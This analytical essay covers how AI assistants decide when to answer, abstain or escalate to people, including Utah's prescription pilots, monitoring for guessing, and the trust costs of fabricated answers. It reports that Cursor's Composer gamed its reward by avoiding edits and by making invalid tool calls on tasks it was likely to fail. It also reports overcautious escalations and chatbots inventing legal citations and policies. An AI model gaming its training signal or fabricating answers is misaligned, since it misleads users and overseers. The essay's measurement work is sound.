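Suppose the assistant escalates 150 requests a day and each takes a person six minutes. That is 15 hours of work a day, which two people on seven-and-a-half-hour shifts could just manage if they did nothing else. If each can spend only six hours a day on the queue, they clear 120 requests and leave 30. After 20 working days, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait a week.

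The quickest way to relieve the backlog is to lower the threshold until the assistant escalates only 120 requests a day and answers the other 30 itself. If each of those answers has an 85% chance of being right, four or five employees a day get a wrong one. The manager sees the backlog disappear, but the new errors aren't recorded anywhere.

Some lowering can be justified, because in a full queue each new request delays all the others, which raises a. The escalation rule can also run backwards to show what a threshold t implies:

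a = L − t(1 + L).

If L is 9 and a manager lowers the threshold to 0.6, the implied value of a is 3, so the company is treating each handover as a loss equal to the gain from three correct answers. If nobody would defend that figure, the company needs more reviewers or fewer unnecessary escalations.

One way to cut escalations is to find recurring questions. If 40 of the 150 daily requests concern the same missing rule, writing it down could save four hours a day. Another is to stop sending people questions they can't answer either. Once the assistant has ruled out answering, the queue should depend on the person's chance of being right rather than the assistant's confidence. Sorting by lowest confidence may put the questions people can't answer at the top.

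Learning to defer can make congestion worse because the best expert receives the most cases. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* describes this imbalance as common in practice, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats congested experts as part of the deferral problem for language models. An expert who is right 98% of the time but has a week's backlog may be a worse choice than one who is right 95% of the time and available now.

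### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has published unusually detailed documents about an escalation route that is already in use. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests in the state, under an agreement that suspends some of Utah's licensing rules. The system covers about 190 common drugs and can't start new treatments or change doses.

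The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out what happens when the prescription renewal system can't proceed. If the system can't identify the patient or read the prescription label, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives a support address. A case goes to a physician licensed in Utah if a national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, looks complex, contains conflicting information or suggests complications from the drug. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician.

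Most of these triggers depend on facts about the case rather than on the model's confidence. A second pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric drugs, goes further. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it requires an immediate handover if a patient asks for one or shows signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Fixed rules like these make sense where an error could be fatal, because as L grows, the threshold L/(1 + L) approaches 1 and no realistic confidence score is high enough to meet it.

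Doctronic's results for the first five months appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and with 69% of the escalations. Out of 100 cases, that gives:

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
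| Renew | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 (found it overly cautious) |

The nine unnecessary escalations in the pilot amount to false abstentions, and they matter more as routine review shrinks. Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, every renewal after it goes out for the next 1,000, and then only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At that last stage, out of every 100 cases, physicians would still see 28 escalations but only four to seven renewals. About a quarter of the cases they see would be escalations they consider unnecessary.

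That creates pressure to loosen the threshold even without a backlog. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes a founder of the company saying it can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office said overcaution was welcome in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Unless the system gets better at distinguishing the nine unnecessary escalations from the nineteen justified ones, tuning it to approve more will make it approve some requests from both groups.

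Coverage also looks much lower from the patient's side. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, or about a quarter, based on figures that journalists obtained from the state. The 72% probably leaves out requests that failed an identity check or that patients abandoned, though the longer period may explain part of the difference.

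Some escalations happened because the patient needed new laboratory tests, which a physician reading the file can't supply either. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) similarly notes that, for the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, the pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure and the AI can't. The best person to receive a request is whoever can get the missing information, who may not be the most senior person.

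### Reviewers who approve too readily

Handing a draft to a person helps only if that person would reject a bad one. People tend to go along with a machine's suggestions, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer of parental-leave answers has less training for the task and probably less time.

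In Utah, the physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. The high agreement rate could mean that the system was right or that the reviewers, who were Doctronic's own physicians, were lenient. Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of renewals that either a first or a second physician approved. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned and approved about two thirds of them, so the second review could only raise the total. If second physicians had also checked the approved cases and questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the renewals.

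Physicians also disagree among themselves, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, the State of Utah says reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. Legion's pilot requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, so reviewers can disagree with the system at most four times. At the 9% disagreement rate seen in Doctronic's pilot, they would disagree about 22 times. Legion's pilot covers a narrower group of drugs, so its reviewers may disagree less often. Still, a company that must exceed 98% has a reason to prefer physicians who rarely object, much as a developer judged on accuracy has a reason to prefer a model that rarely declines.

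A company can test its reviewers by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, provided that any test draft they approve can't reach a user. It can also hide each draft until the reviewer has written down an answer. Hiding the draft makes review slower, so it suits requests where L is high.

A reviewer can't catch errors in drafts that nobody sends for review. The last phase of both Doctronic's and Legion's pilots relies on reviewing a monthly sample. If a system issues 1,000 renewals in a month, ten of them wrong, and a physician who never makes a mistake checks a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

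## Monitoring for guessing: falling abstention with flat acceptance

Few companies can check every answer their assistant gives, and a monthly sample can miss errors. But most can count how many requests the assistant declines and how many of its answers users keep. If the assistant starts answering requests it used to decline and acceptance stays flat, the new answers may be guesses.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this sign in a deployed system, so it is an inference from arithmetic and a few related results. The closest published advice, an outside contributor's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, recommends tracking how often a system declines alongside its error rate on the requests it answers, broken down by subgroup and type of input. But its measure combines abstentions with safety refusals, and an operator who already knew the error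 rate would have little need for a warning sign.

### Two meanings of "flat"

Take the assistant that receives 1,000 requests a month and answers 800, of which users accept 640. After an update, its abstention rate falls from 20% to 5%, so it now answers 950. Marginal acceptance estimates how many of the 150 extra answers users accepted:

marginal acceptance = change in accepted yield ÷ change in coverage.

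"Flat acceptance" could mean that the number of accepted answers stays the same, or that the acceptance rate does.

| | Before | After, same number accepted | After, same acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 800 | 950 | 950 |
| Accepted | 640 | 640 | 760 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Accepted yield | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Marginal acceptance | – | 0 ÷ 15 = 0% | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |

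If the number stays at 640, the extra answers added nothing that users wanted. This case is fairly easy to spot, because the acceptance rate drops by 13 points. It is also the less harmful one, since users rejected the bad answers.

If the acceptance rate stays at 80%, users accepted 120 of the 150 extra answers. The update may have improved the system, the month's requests may have been easier, or users and reviewers may be accepting guesses. The acceptance figures are the same in all three cases, and only checking whether the answers are correct can distinguish them. A system that declines sensibly declines the requests it is least likely to get right, so the new answers would be expected to do worse than the old ones. If they do just as well, someone should find out why, even though a manager will probably see higher coverage with no loss of quality.

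Real results will often fall between the two. If the acceptance rate falls from 80% to 75%, marginal acceptance is 48%. Each one-point drop in the overall rate means a drop of about 6.3 points in marginal acceptance (0.95 ÷ 0.15), because the 150 new answers are only part of the 950 that the overall rate covers. A drop that looks like noise on a dashboard can therefore mean that users rejected about half of the new answers.

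Even a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the extra answers were worth giving. Suppose the 120 accepted answers were correct and the other 30 were wrong. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 9, the extra answers score 120 − 270 = −150, even though the acceptance rate didn't change.

### How far to trust the figure

The formula attributes the whole change to the 150 extra answers, which is right only if users accept answers to the other 800 requests as often as before. An update usually changes those answers too. If clearer writing raises their acceptance rate by 5 points, users accept 40 more of them, which adds 27 points to marginal acceptance however bad the new answers are.

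Chance matters as well. Suppose the true accepted yield is 64% in both months. With 1,000 requests a month, the difference between the two measured yields has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.042.

Dividing by the 0.15 change in coverage gives a margin of about ±28 points on marginal acceptance. If the acceptance rate stays at 80%, the margin is about ±22 points. With 10,000 requests a month, the ±28-point margin shrinks to ±9.

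Marginal acceptance can't be estimated usefully when abstention changes only slightly. If the abstention rate fell from 20% to 18%, the margin of error on 1,000 requests would be ±210 percentage points. The measure is therefore useful after a release that clearly changes how often the system declines, but it makes a poor weekly statistic.

### Figures from code editors

Some code editors suggest the programmer's next edit, or show nothing if they can't predict it well enough. Their coverage is the share of opportunities at which they show a suggestion. GitHub has published changes in coverage and acceptance for three updates to its Copilot tool, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report both changes for a similar tool from Cursor in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The last column below gives the product of the two changes, with GitHub's percentages taken as relative changes.

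| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

GitHub's May update and Cursor's each removed about a fifth of suggestions, and programmers accepted as many as before. This is the reverse of a system answering more often without getting more answers accepted. The simplest explanation is that the removed suggestions had added almost nothing to the number accepted. However, the remaining suggestions may also have improved enough to make up for lost acceptances.

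The April update shows why that matters. Accepted suggestions rose by 30% although the tool showed only 18% more, so marginal acceptance was about 1.7 times the old rate. The extra suggestions are unlikely to have been that much better than the usual ones, so the update probably improved the usual ones too, as GitHub's account of better overall quality suggests.

Cursor trained its tool directly on acceptance. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is the threshold L/(1 + L) with L = 1/3, but with acceptance in place of correctness. That substitution is reasonable for code, because programmers know what they meant to type. But an assistant trained this way on employees'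 questions about parental leave would be rewarded for any invented rule that they believed.

Acceptance can mislead even for code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts accepted characters that stay in the code. It does a similar check on its automatic code reviewer, which makes no comment in 29% of reviews. According to *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub tracks whether programmers resolve flagged problems before merging the code. The company with the leave assistant could likewise check whether employees who accepted an answer later asked human resources the same question.

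### A year of fewer refusals

One public audit measures correctness instead of acceptance. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests leading chatbots with false claims from the news, and its analysts grade the replies. The table uses figures for ten chatbots from *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the last row is the remainder.

| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
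|---|---|---|
| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Refuted it | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots answered 31 percentage points more often but were right only 14 points more often. Calculated the same way as marginal acceptance, about 45% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 74% of the answers given in 2024 (51 out of 69). In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader "fail rate" that counts declining as a failure. This headline figure improved from 49% to 35% even though false answers nearly doubled.

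NewsGuard blames web search, which lets chatbots answer more questions but also exposes them to unreliable pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the same changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. Some earlier refusals concerned sensitive topics, so they may have been safety refusals.

The comparison is also less reliable than the table suggests, because the claims change from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports only 20% false answers, so most of the year's increase could have appeared in a single month. The formula can also give an impossible result. In NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots declined 21.67% of the time and refuted the claim 38% of the time. By July 2025 those figures were 5% and 75%. Correct answers rose by 37 points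 and coverage by under 17, which implies that 222% of the extra answers were correct. The formula fails here because answers to the other questions also changed, the questions were different, and NewsGuard had added an eleventh chatbot. A company comparing two months of ordinary traffic has the same problem.

### Replaying old requests

The cleanest way to rule out easier requests as the cause is to save the 200 requests that the old version declined and run both versions on them with the same documents. Rerunning the old version matters because a model that samples its words may decline a request one day and answer it the next. If the old version now answers 20 of the 200 and the new one answers 150, the update accounts for about 130 of those 150 answers.

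Replaying the other 800 requests would also reveal answers that the new version has stopped giving. Totals can hide these changes. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes a model that began refusing different questions but refused the same number overall. The study therefore compares refusals question by question and subtracts the change seen when the original model is rerun. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* similarly counts how many right answers and how many wrong answers become abstentions.

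A replay is worthwhile even when an update has nothing to do with declining. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that further training on answers lowered the correct-abstention rate from 67.9% to 61.9% at the strictest setting, with the same method of detecting when to abstain. Microsoft's *Track quality over time* recommends running a stable set of prompts on each version. It also treats an unexplained improvement in scores as a warning, since the test may be measuring the wrong thing.

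### Auditing the new answers

A replay shows which requests have new answers, but a person still has to check whether those answers are right. Checking the 150 new answers at six minutes each takes 15 hours. A random sample of 150 from all 950 answers would take just as long to check but include only about 24 of the new ones.

The company should mix in some older answers so the auditor can't tell which are new, and show each answer only after the auditor has looked up the correct one. Suppose users accepted 120 of the new answers but the audit finds only 60 correct. Then users accepted at least 60 wrong guesses, which the flat acceptance rate didn't reveal.

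### Seeding unanswerable requests

A company can also plant requests that it knows the assistant can't answer. One way is to take a question that the handbook answers and run it twice, first with the relevant page and then without it. The assistant should answer the first time and decline the second. AI Evals FAQ's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* likewise passes a model only if it answers the answerable questions and declines the others.

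It is hard to be sure that a request has no answer. De and Pavuluri set a high standard by showing through measurement that their transcripts held no information about pain. For document systems, Khoeurn and colleagues recorded why each of their unanswerable questions had no answer and how they had searched the reports. Someone has to repeat that search whenever the documents change.

Seeded questions give a clear result from few requests. If the assistant declines 90 of 100 before an update and 60 after it, the drop is 30 points, with a margin of error of about ±11 points. Unlike acceptance, this measures guessing directly, but only on the kinds of question that somebody thought to plant, and users will ask other kinds.

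### Breaking the figures down

Requests can become easier without anyone noticing. Suppose the assistant gets two kinds of request, simple look-ups and questions about exceptions to the rules. Each cell gives the number of requests, answers and accepted answers.

| Type of request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple look-ups | 600 / 600 / 540 | 800 / 800 / 710 |
| Exceptions | 400 / 200 / 100 | 200 / 150 / 50 |
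| All | 1,000 / 800 / 640 | 1,000 / 950 / 760 |

The overall acceptance rate was 80% in both months, and marginal acceptance was also 80%. For exceptions, however, the acceptance rate fell from 50% to 33%. Coverage of these questions rose from 50% to 75%, but their accepted yield stayed at 25%, so their marginal acceptance was zero. The overall rate stayed flat despite this because of the extra look-ups.

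Splitting the data also leaves fewer requests in each group, which widens the margins of error. The margin for the exceptions is about ±29 points, even though coverage of them changed a lot. A company that checks twenty groups should expect about one false alarm at the usual 95% confidence level, so a worrying result in one group is a reason to audit that group's answers before blaming the update.

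### When success rises because the system declines more

A rise in abstention can also look like progress. In *The Success Metric That Improved Because the Model Declined the Hard Cases*, Pan imagines a dashboard where task completion climbs from 71% to 78% after a model upgrade because the new model declines more of the hard tasks.

Suppose the leave assistant starts declining another 100 requests, and users had been accepting half of its answers to them. It now answers 700 requests, and users accept 590 of those answers. The acceptance rate rises from 80% to 84%, but the accepted yield falls from 64% to 59%. Marginal acceptance is −5 ÷ −10, or 50%, so users had been accepting one of every two answers the system withdrew. Pan's remedy is to plot, for each type of request, the share attempted next to the success rate on those attempts. A release should not go out if attempts have dropped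 beyond a set limit, unless the team has recorded a deliberate decision to allow it.

Codeium, a maker of coding tools, multiplied such factors into one number, the characters accepted per opportunity. In *The Golden Metrics*, Nick describes a larger model that raised the acceptance rate by several points but lowered this number, because the model was slower and fewer suggestions reached programmers before they had moved on. Nick argues that nobody can raise the number substantially by cutting corners. It can reveal a tool that declines too much, but it doesn't protect against guessing, because every accepted guess raises it.

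Training can produce the same distortion. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, and part of the reward depends on the edits it makes. An edit that Composer didn't make couldn't lower its reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate was falling steeply when they caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Earlier, they had discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its score.

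Sinha and McDonald (2026) come closest in research to measuring marginal acceptance. Their paper, *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, checks responses against known answers instead of by whether users accept them. They gave 13 models 614 questions about X-ray and scan reports, a quarter of them unanswerable. They then added one example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, which already held two answerable examples.

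Across all the models, the new example removed 73 false answers to unanswerable questions but added 18. It also made the models decline 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. About three quarters of those lost answers were good, meaning they scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answer, so the models lost nearly three good answers for each false one removed. One model, LLaMA 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers, so the ratio was worse for most of the others.

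The standard score, which combines both kinds of question, fell only from 0.706 to 0.693, so it barely reflected how much behaviour had changed. It was also a poor measure of guessing before the change. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and LLaMA 4 Maverick 0.710, but Sonnet answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick 23%.

### What counts as an abstention

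All these calculations need an abstention rate, which is hard to measure partly because the same hedged reply could be an abstention in one count and an error in another. The labelling prompt that Xie and colleagues used for their early-stopping study counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, along with replies that state an assumption. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a chatbot as spreading misinformation if it repeats a false claim, even with a caveat.

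Two ways of labelling abstentions can give rates that differ by more than the change a company is trying to detect. Moon labelled one model's replies in two ways. A grader that judged the meaning of each reply found abstentions in 20% of them, while a rule that required an explicit declaration found 1%. That 19-point gap is larger than the 15-point fall in abstention in the running example.

Changes in phrasing can also move a reply from one category to another. *DeclineCraft* found that switching on written reasoning made models abstain on some questions where they had previously denied the premise, and deny the premise on others where they had abstained. For the leave assistant, abstaining would be "I can't find a carry-over rule", and denying the premise would be "there is no carry-over rule", which may be a guess.

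Users' phrasing also affects how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on evidence that did not settle a claim. When the user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41 points for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model. When an earlier assistant message had stated the claim confidently, abstention fell by 32 points for Google's Gemma. Part of the rise may come from the labelling rule, which counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention. A company that rewrites the sample questions on its assistant's home page could shift the assistant's abstention rate without changing the model.

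Large services usually use a language model to label the replies, and it makes mistakes, as the one in the Korean policy study did. Suppose a labeller correctly labels 90% of real abstentions and mislabels 5% of answers as abstentions. The table shows two updates that can't be distinguished using its labels.

| Month | Real abstentions | Caught | Answers mislabelled | Labelled abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
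| Before | 200 | 180 | 40 | 22% |
| After, the assistant declines less | 50 | 45 | 48 | 9% |
| After, only its wording changes | 200 | 50 | 40 | 9% |

In the last row, the assistant has stopped writing "I can't find this" and now writes "the handbook is silent on this point", which the labeller labels as an abstention only a quarter of the time. The assistant is guessing no more than before, but measured abstention falls by 13 points while the number of accepted answers stays at 640, which is the same pattern that warns of guessing. Correcting for the labeller's usual error rate wouldn't help, because the update changed that rate.

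The record can also be wrong before labelling starts. *The Refusal Audit* points out that a filter between the model and the user may replace an answer with a refusal, while the model's own log still shows the answer. The company should therefore label what the user saw. It should also keep hedges in a separate category and relabel both months under the same rules. Before ordering 15 hours of audits, someone should read about 100 replies from each month, which would reveal a change in wording within an hour.

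## What fabricated answers cost in trust

Suppose the employee who asked about parental leave gets the invented reply, "Yes, up to ten days, if you use them by 31 March", and plans a trip around it. In February, human resources tells her that the company has no such rule. Over the winter she has also asked the assistant about sick pay, notice periods and expenses. Those answers read just like the false one, so she can't tell from the wording which to trust. Discovering one false answer therefore lowers her confidence in the answers she had already accepted and in the next one she gets.

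An abstention would have done less damage. If the assistant had said "None of the documents I can search covers this," her question would have stayed open, but she would have had no reason to doubt what it told her about sick pay.

### When checking pays

Suppose it takes 2 minutes to check an answer against the handbook, and a fabrication that slips through costs the company 200 minutes of work to put right. If a share f of the answers are fabrications, accepting an answer unchecked costs 200f minutes on average. Checking is cheaper when

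200f > 2, so f > 0.01.

The table gives the costs for 1,000 answers.

| Fabrications | Cost of checking nothing | Cost of checking everything | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.5%) | 17 hours | 33 hours | Check nothing |
| 10 (1%) | 33 hours | 33 hours | Either |
| 20 (2%) | 67 hours | 33 hours | Check everything |

When the fabrication rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, employees get only 15 more fabrications per 1,000 answers, but checking every answer becomes worthwhile, which adds about 33 hours of work. All but 40 minutes of that time is spent checking sound answers. If asking the assistant is three minutes faster than searching the handbook, a two-minute check reduces the saving to one minute.

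The 200 minutes corresponds to the error penalty L. If a mistake wastes 2,000 minutes instead, checking saves time once more than 0.1% of answers are fabricated. The calculation also assumes that checks catch every fabrication. If they catch only half, each check saves half as much time on average, so with a 200-minute loss the threshold rises to 2%.

In practice the employee doesn't know the fabrication rate and has to estimate it from what she has seen. Suppose she starts out believing that it is 0.5%, as firmly as if she had checked 200 answers and found one fabrication. Her estimate is then

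(1 + fabrications found) ÷ (200 + answers checked).

If she checks 20 answers and finds two fabrications, the estimate rises to 3/220, or 1.4%, and checking becomes worthwhile. The estimate falls back to 1% only after another 80 clean checks, which take her 2 hours and 40 minutes. Each further fabrication she finds adds about 100 checks. Answers she accepts unchecked can't restore her trust, because an unnoticed fabrication would look the same as a correct answer. If she stops using the assistant, she never makes the clean checks that could restore it.

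### What readers can tell from the text

Checking would take far less work if people could pick out the doubtful answers by reading them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They had three language models, all now old, answer multiple-choice or trivia questions and explain their answers. The researchers chose questions so that the models' internal confidence, computed from token probabilities, ranged from low to high. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the confidence figure, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

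The table shows how well the models' confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance. Most were not experts in the subjects, and the researchers told those in the trivia test not to look anything up, so the results roughly reflect what readers can tell from the text alone. An employee reading about an unfamiliar leave policy is in much the same position.

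Doubting the model without evidence didn't make participants more accurate. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

In a second experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at telling right from wrong. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though their own choices of answer did not improve. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations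 did not convey.

### Confident errors and slow recovery

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track trust over a series of answers. In each of 60 rounds, a participant saw a made-up question, an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. The participant judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth.

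In ordinary rounds, the system was right 70% of the time. It stated a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so its stated confidence was a useful guide. A control group saw only ordinary rounds. Another group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged the system correctly 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the group that saw the confident errors.

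Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Winnings from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after a single confident error could have been chance. After five such errors, participants mostly relearned when to believe the system, and were right 90% of the time after round 40, against 92% in the control group. But they still bet less, with no rise towards the end of the game.

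The loss of trust seems to come mainly from the mismatch between the system's stated confidence and the result, and the mismatch does most harm when the answer is wrong. Errors alone don't explain the loss. The control group saw about 18 wrong answers in 60 rounds and still bet more as the game went on, while the group with five confident errors saw only three or four more wrong answers. In a third group, the five unusual rounds had right answers with a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%, and bets fell there too, though by less. However, ordinary rounds rarely produce five errors in a row, and a losing streak may reduce trust whatever the stated confidence.

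The bets also measure how sure participants were about when to believe the system, which is narrower than their general opinion of it. A participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that, so a low bet means uncertainty. The employee has the same problem with her old answers.

The game had no sources, so it can't show whether a missing citation lowers trust. In a small pilot study on citations and expressions of uncertainty, Hong and Park note that earlier research found citations raised trust, sometimes too much. If readers take a citation as proof without opening it, an invented one can make a fabricated answer more convincing.

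### Costs on the record

Court decisions are an unusually detailed public record of fabrications, partly because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief in New York that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking a system to support its own answer does not verify that answer. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

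By late November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, though late additions could still raise the recent figures. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

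The total counts decisions rather than sanctions, and nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the American entries and found 587 that involved lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 that listed a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

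Lawyers who lose a court's trust can face restrictions on their work as well as fines. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill reports that the court also placed their firm under a certification requirement for two years, so the firm must give assurances that other firms don't have to give. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after finding fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

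The work of checking also falls on other people. In a January ruling, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented cases waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and can harm the reputations of the judges whose names appear on them (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

Deloitte's refund to the Australian government shows how false references can cast doubt on the rest of a report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the firm to review the system behind its welfare compliance rules, and has since released their correspondence. In August 2025 a journalist passed on an academic's complaint that the report cited works that did not exist. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to format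 and complete citations, and completing a citation is much like filling in a required field. The firm accepted that its use of AI had probably contributed to the errors.

The department wrote that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". It demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive confirms a refund of over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte had the whole report reviewed, corrected it and maintained that the findings stood. The department also complained that Deloitte had not told it about AI's part in the errors, so the false references don't account for all of the lost trust.

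A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis, but the airline refused the discount because its policy ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

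Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. By that reasoning, the company with the leave assistant could not simply leave the 2-minute check to users. The case is weaker evidence about generative AI, because Air Canada never said what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, and the wrong answer may have come from a script.

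In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated, meaning the cited work did not exist. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Checking all 111 million references by hand would take 3.7 million hours at 2 minutes each. Software takes far less time to look up whether a reference exists.

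### What caution costs

Avoiding fabrication by hedging or declining has drawbacks for a system, because people act on confident answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced with different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
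| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are consistent with about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Following the wording is sensible if it matches the system's accuracy. But when a system says "maybe" about a correct answer, most people get no use from the answer. In the betting game, five confident errors reduced later winnings to 4.0 cents a round, and five correct answers given with low confidence reduced them almost as much, to 4.2 cents. The control group won 5.2 cents.

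Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found a much weaker effect when the hedge came before a full answer with links. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some answered without AI, and the rest saw responses from a fictional search engine that was right on four of the eight. In two groups, the researchers began half of the responses with a hedge, regardless of whether the answer was right.

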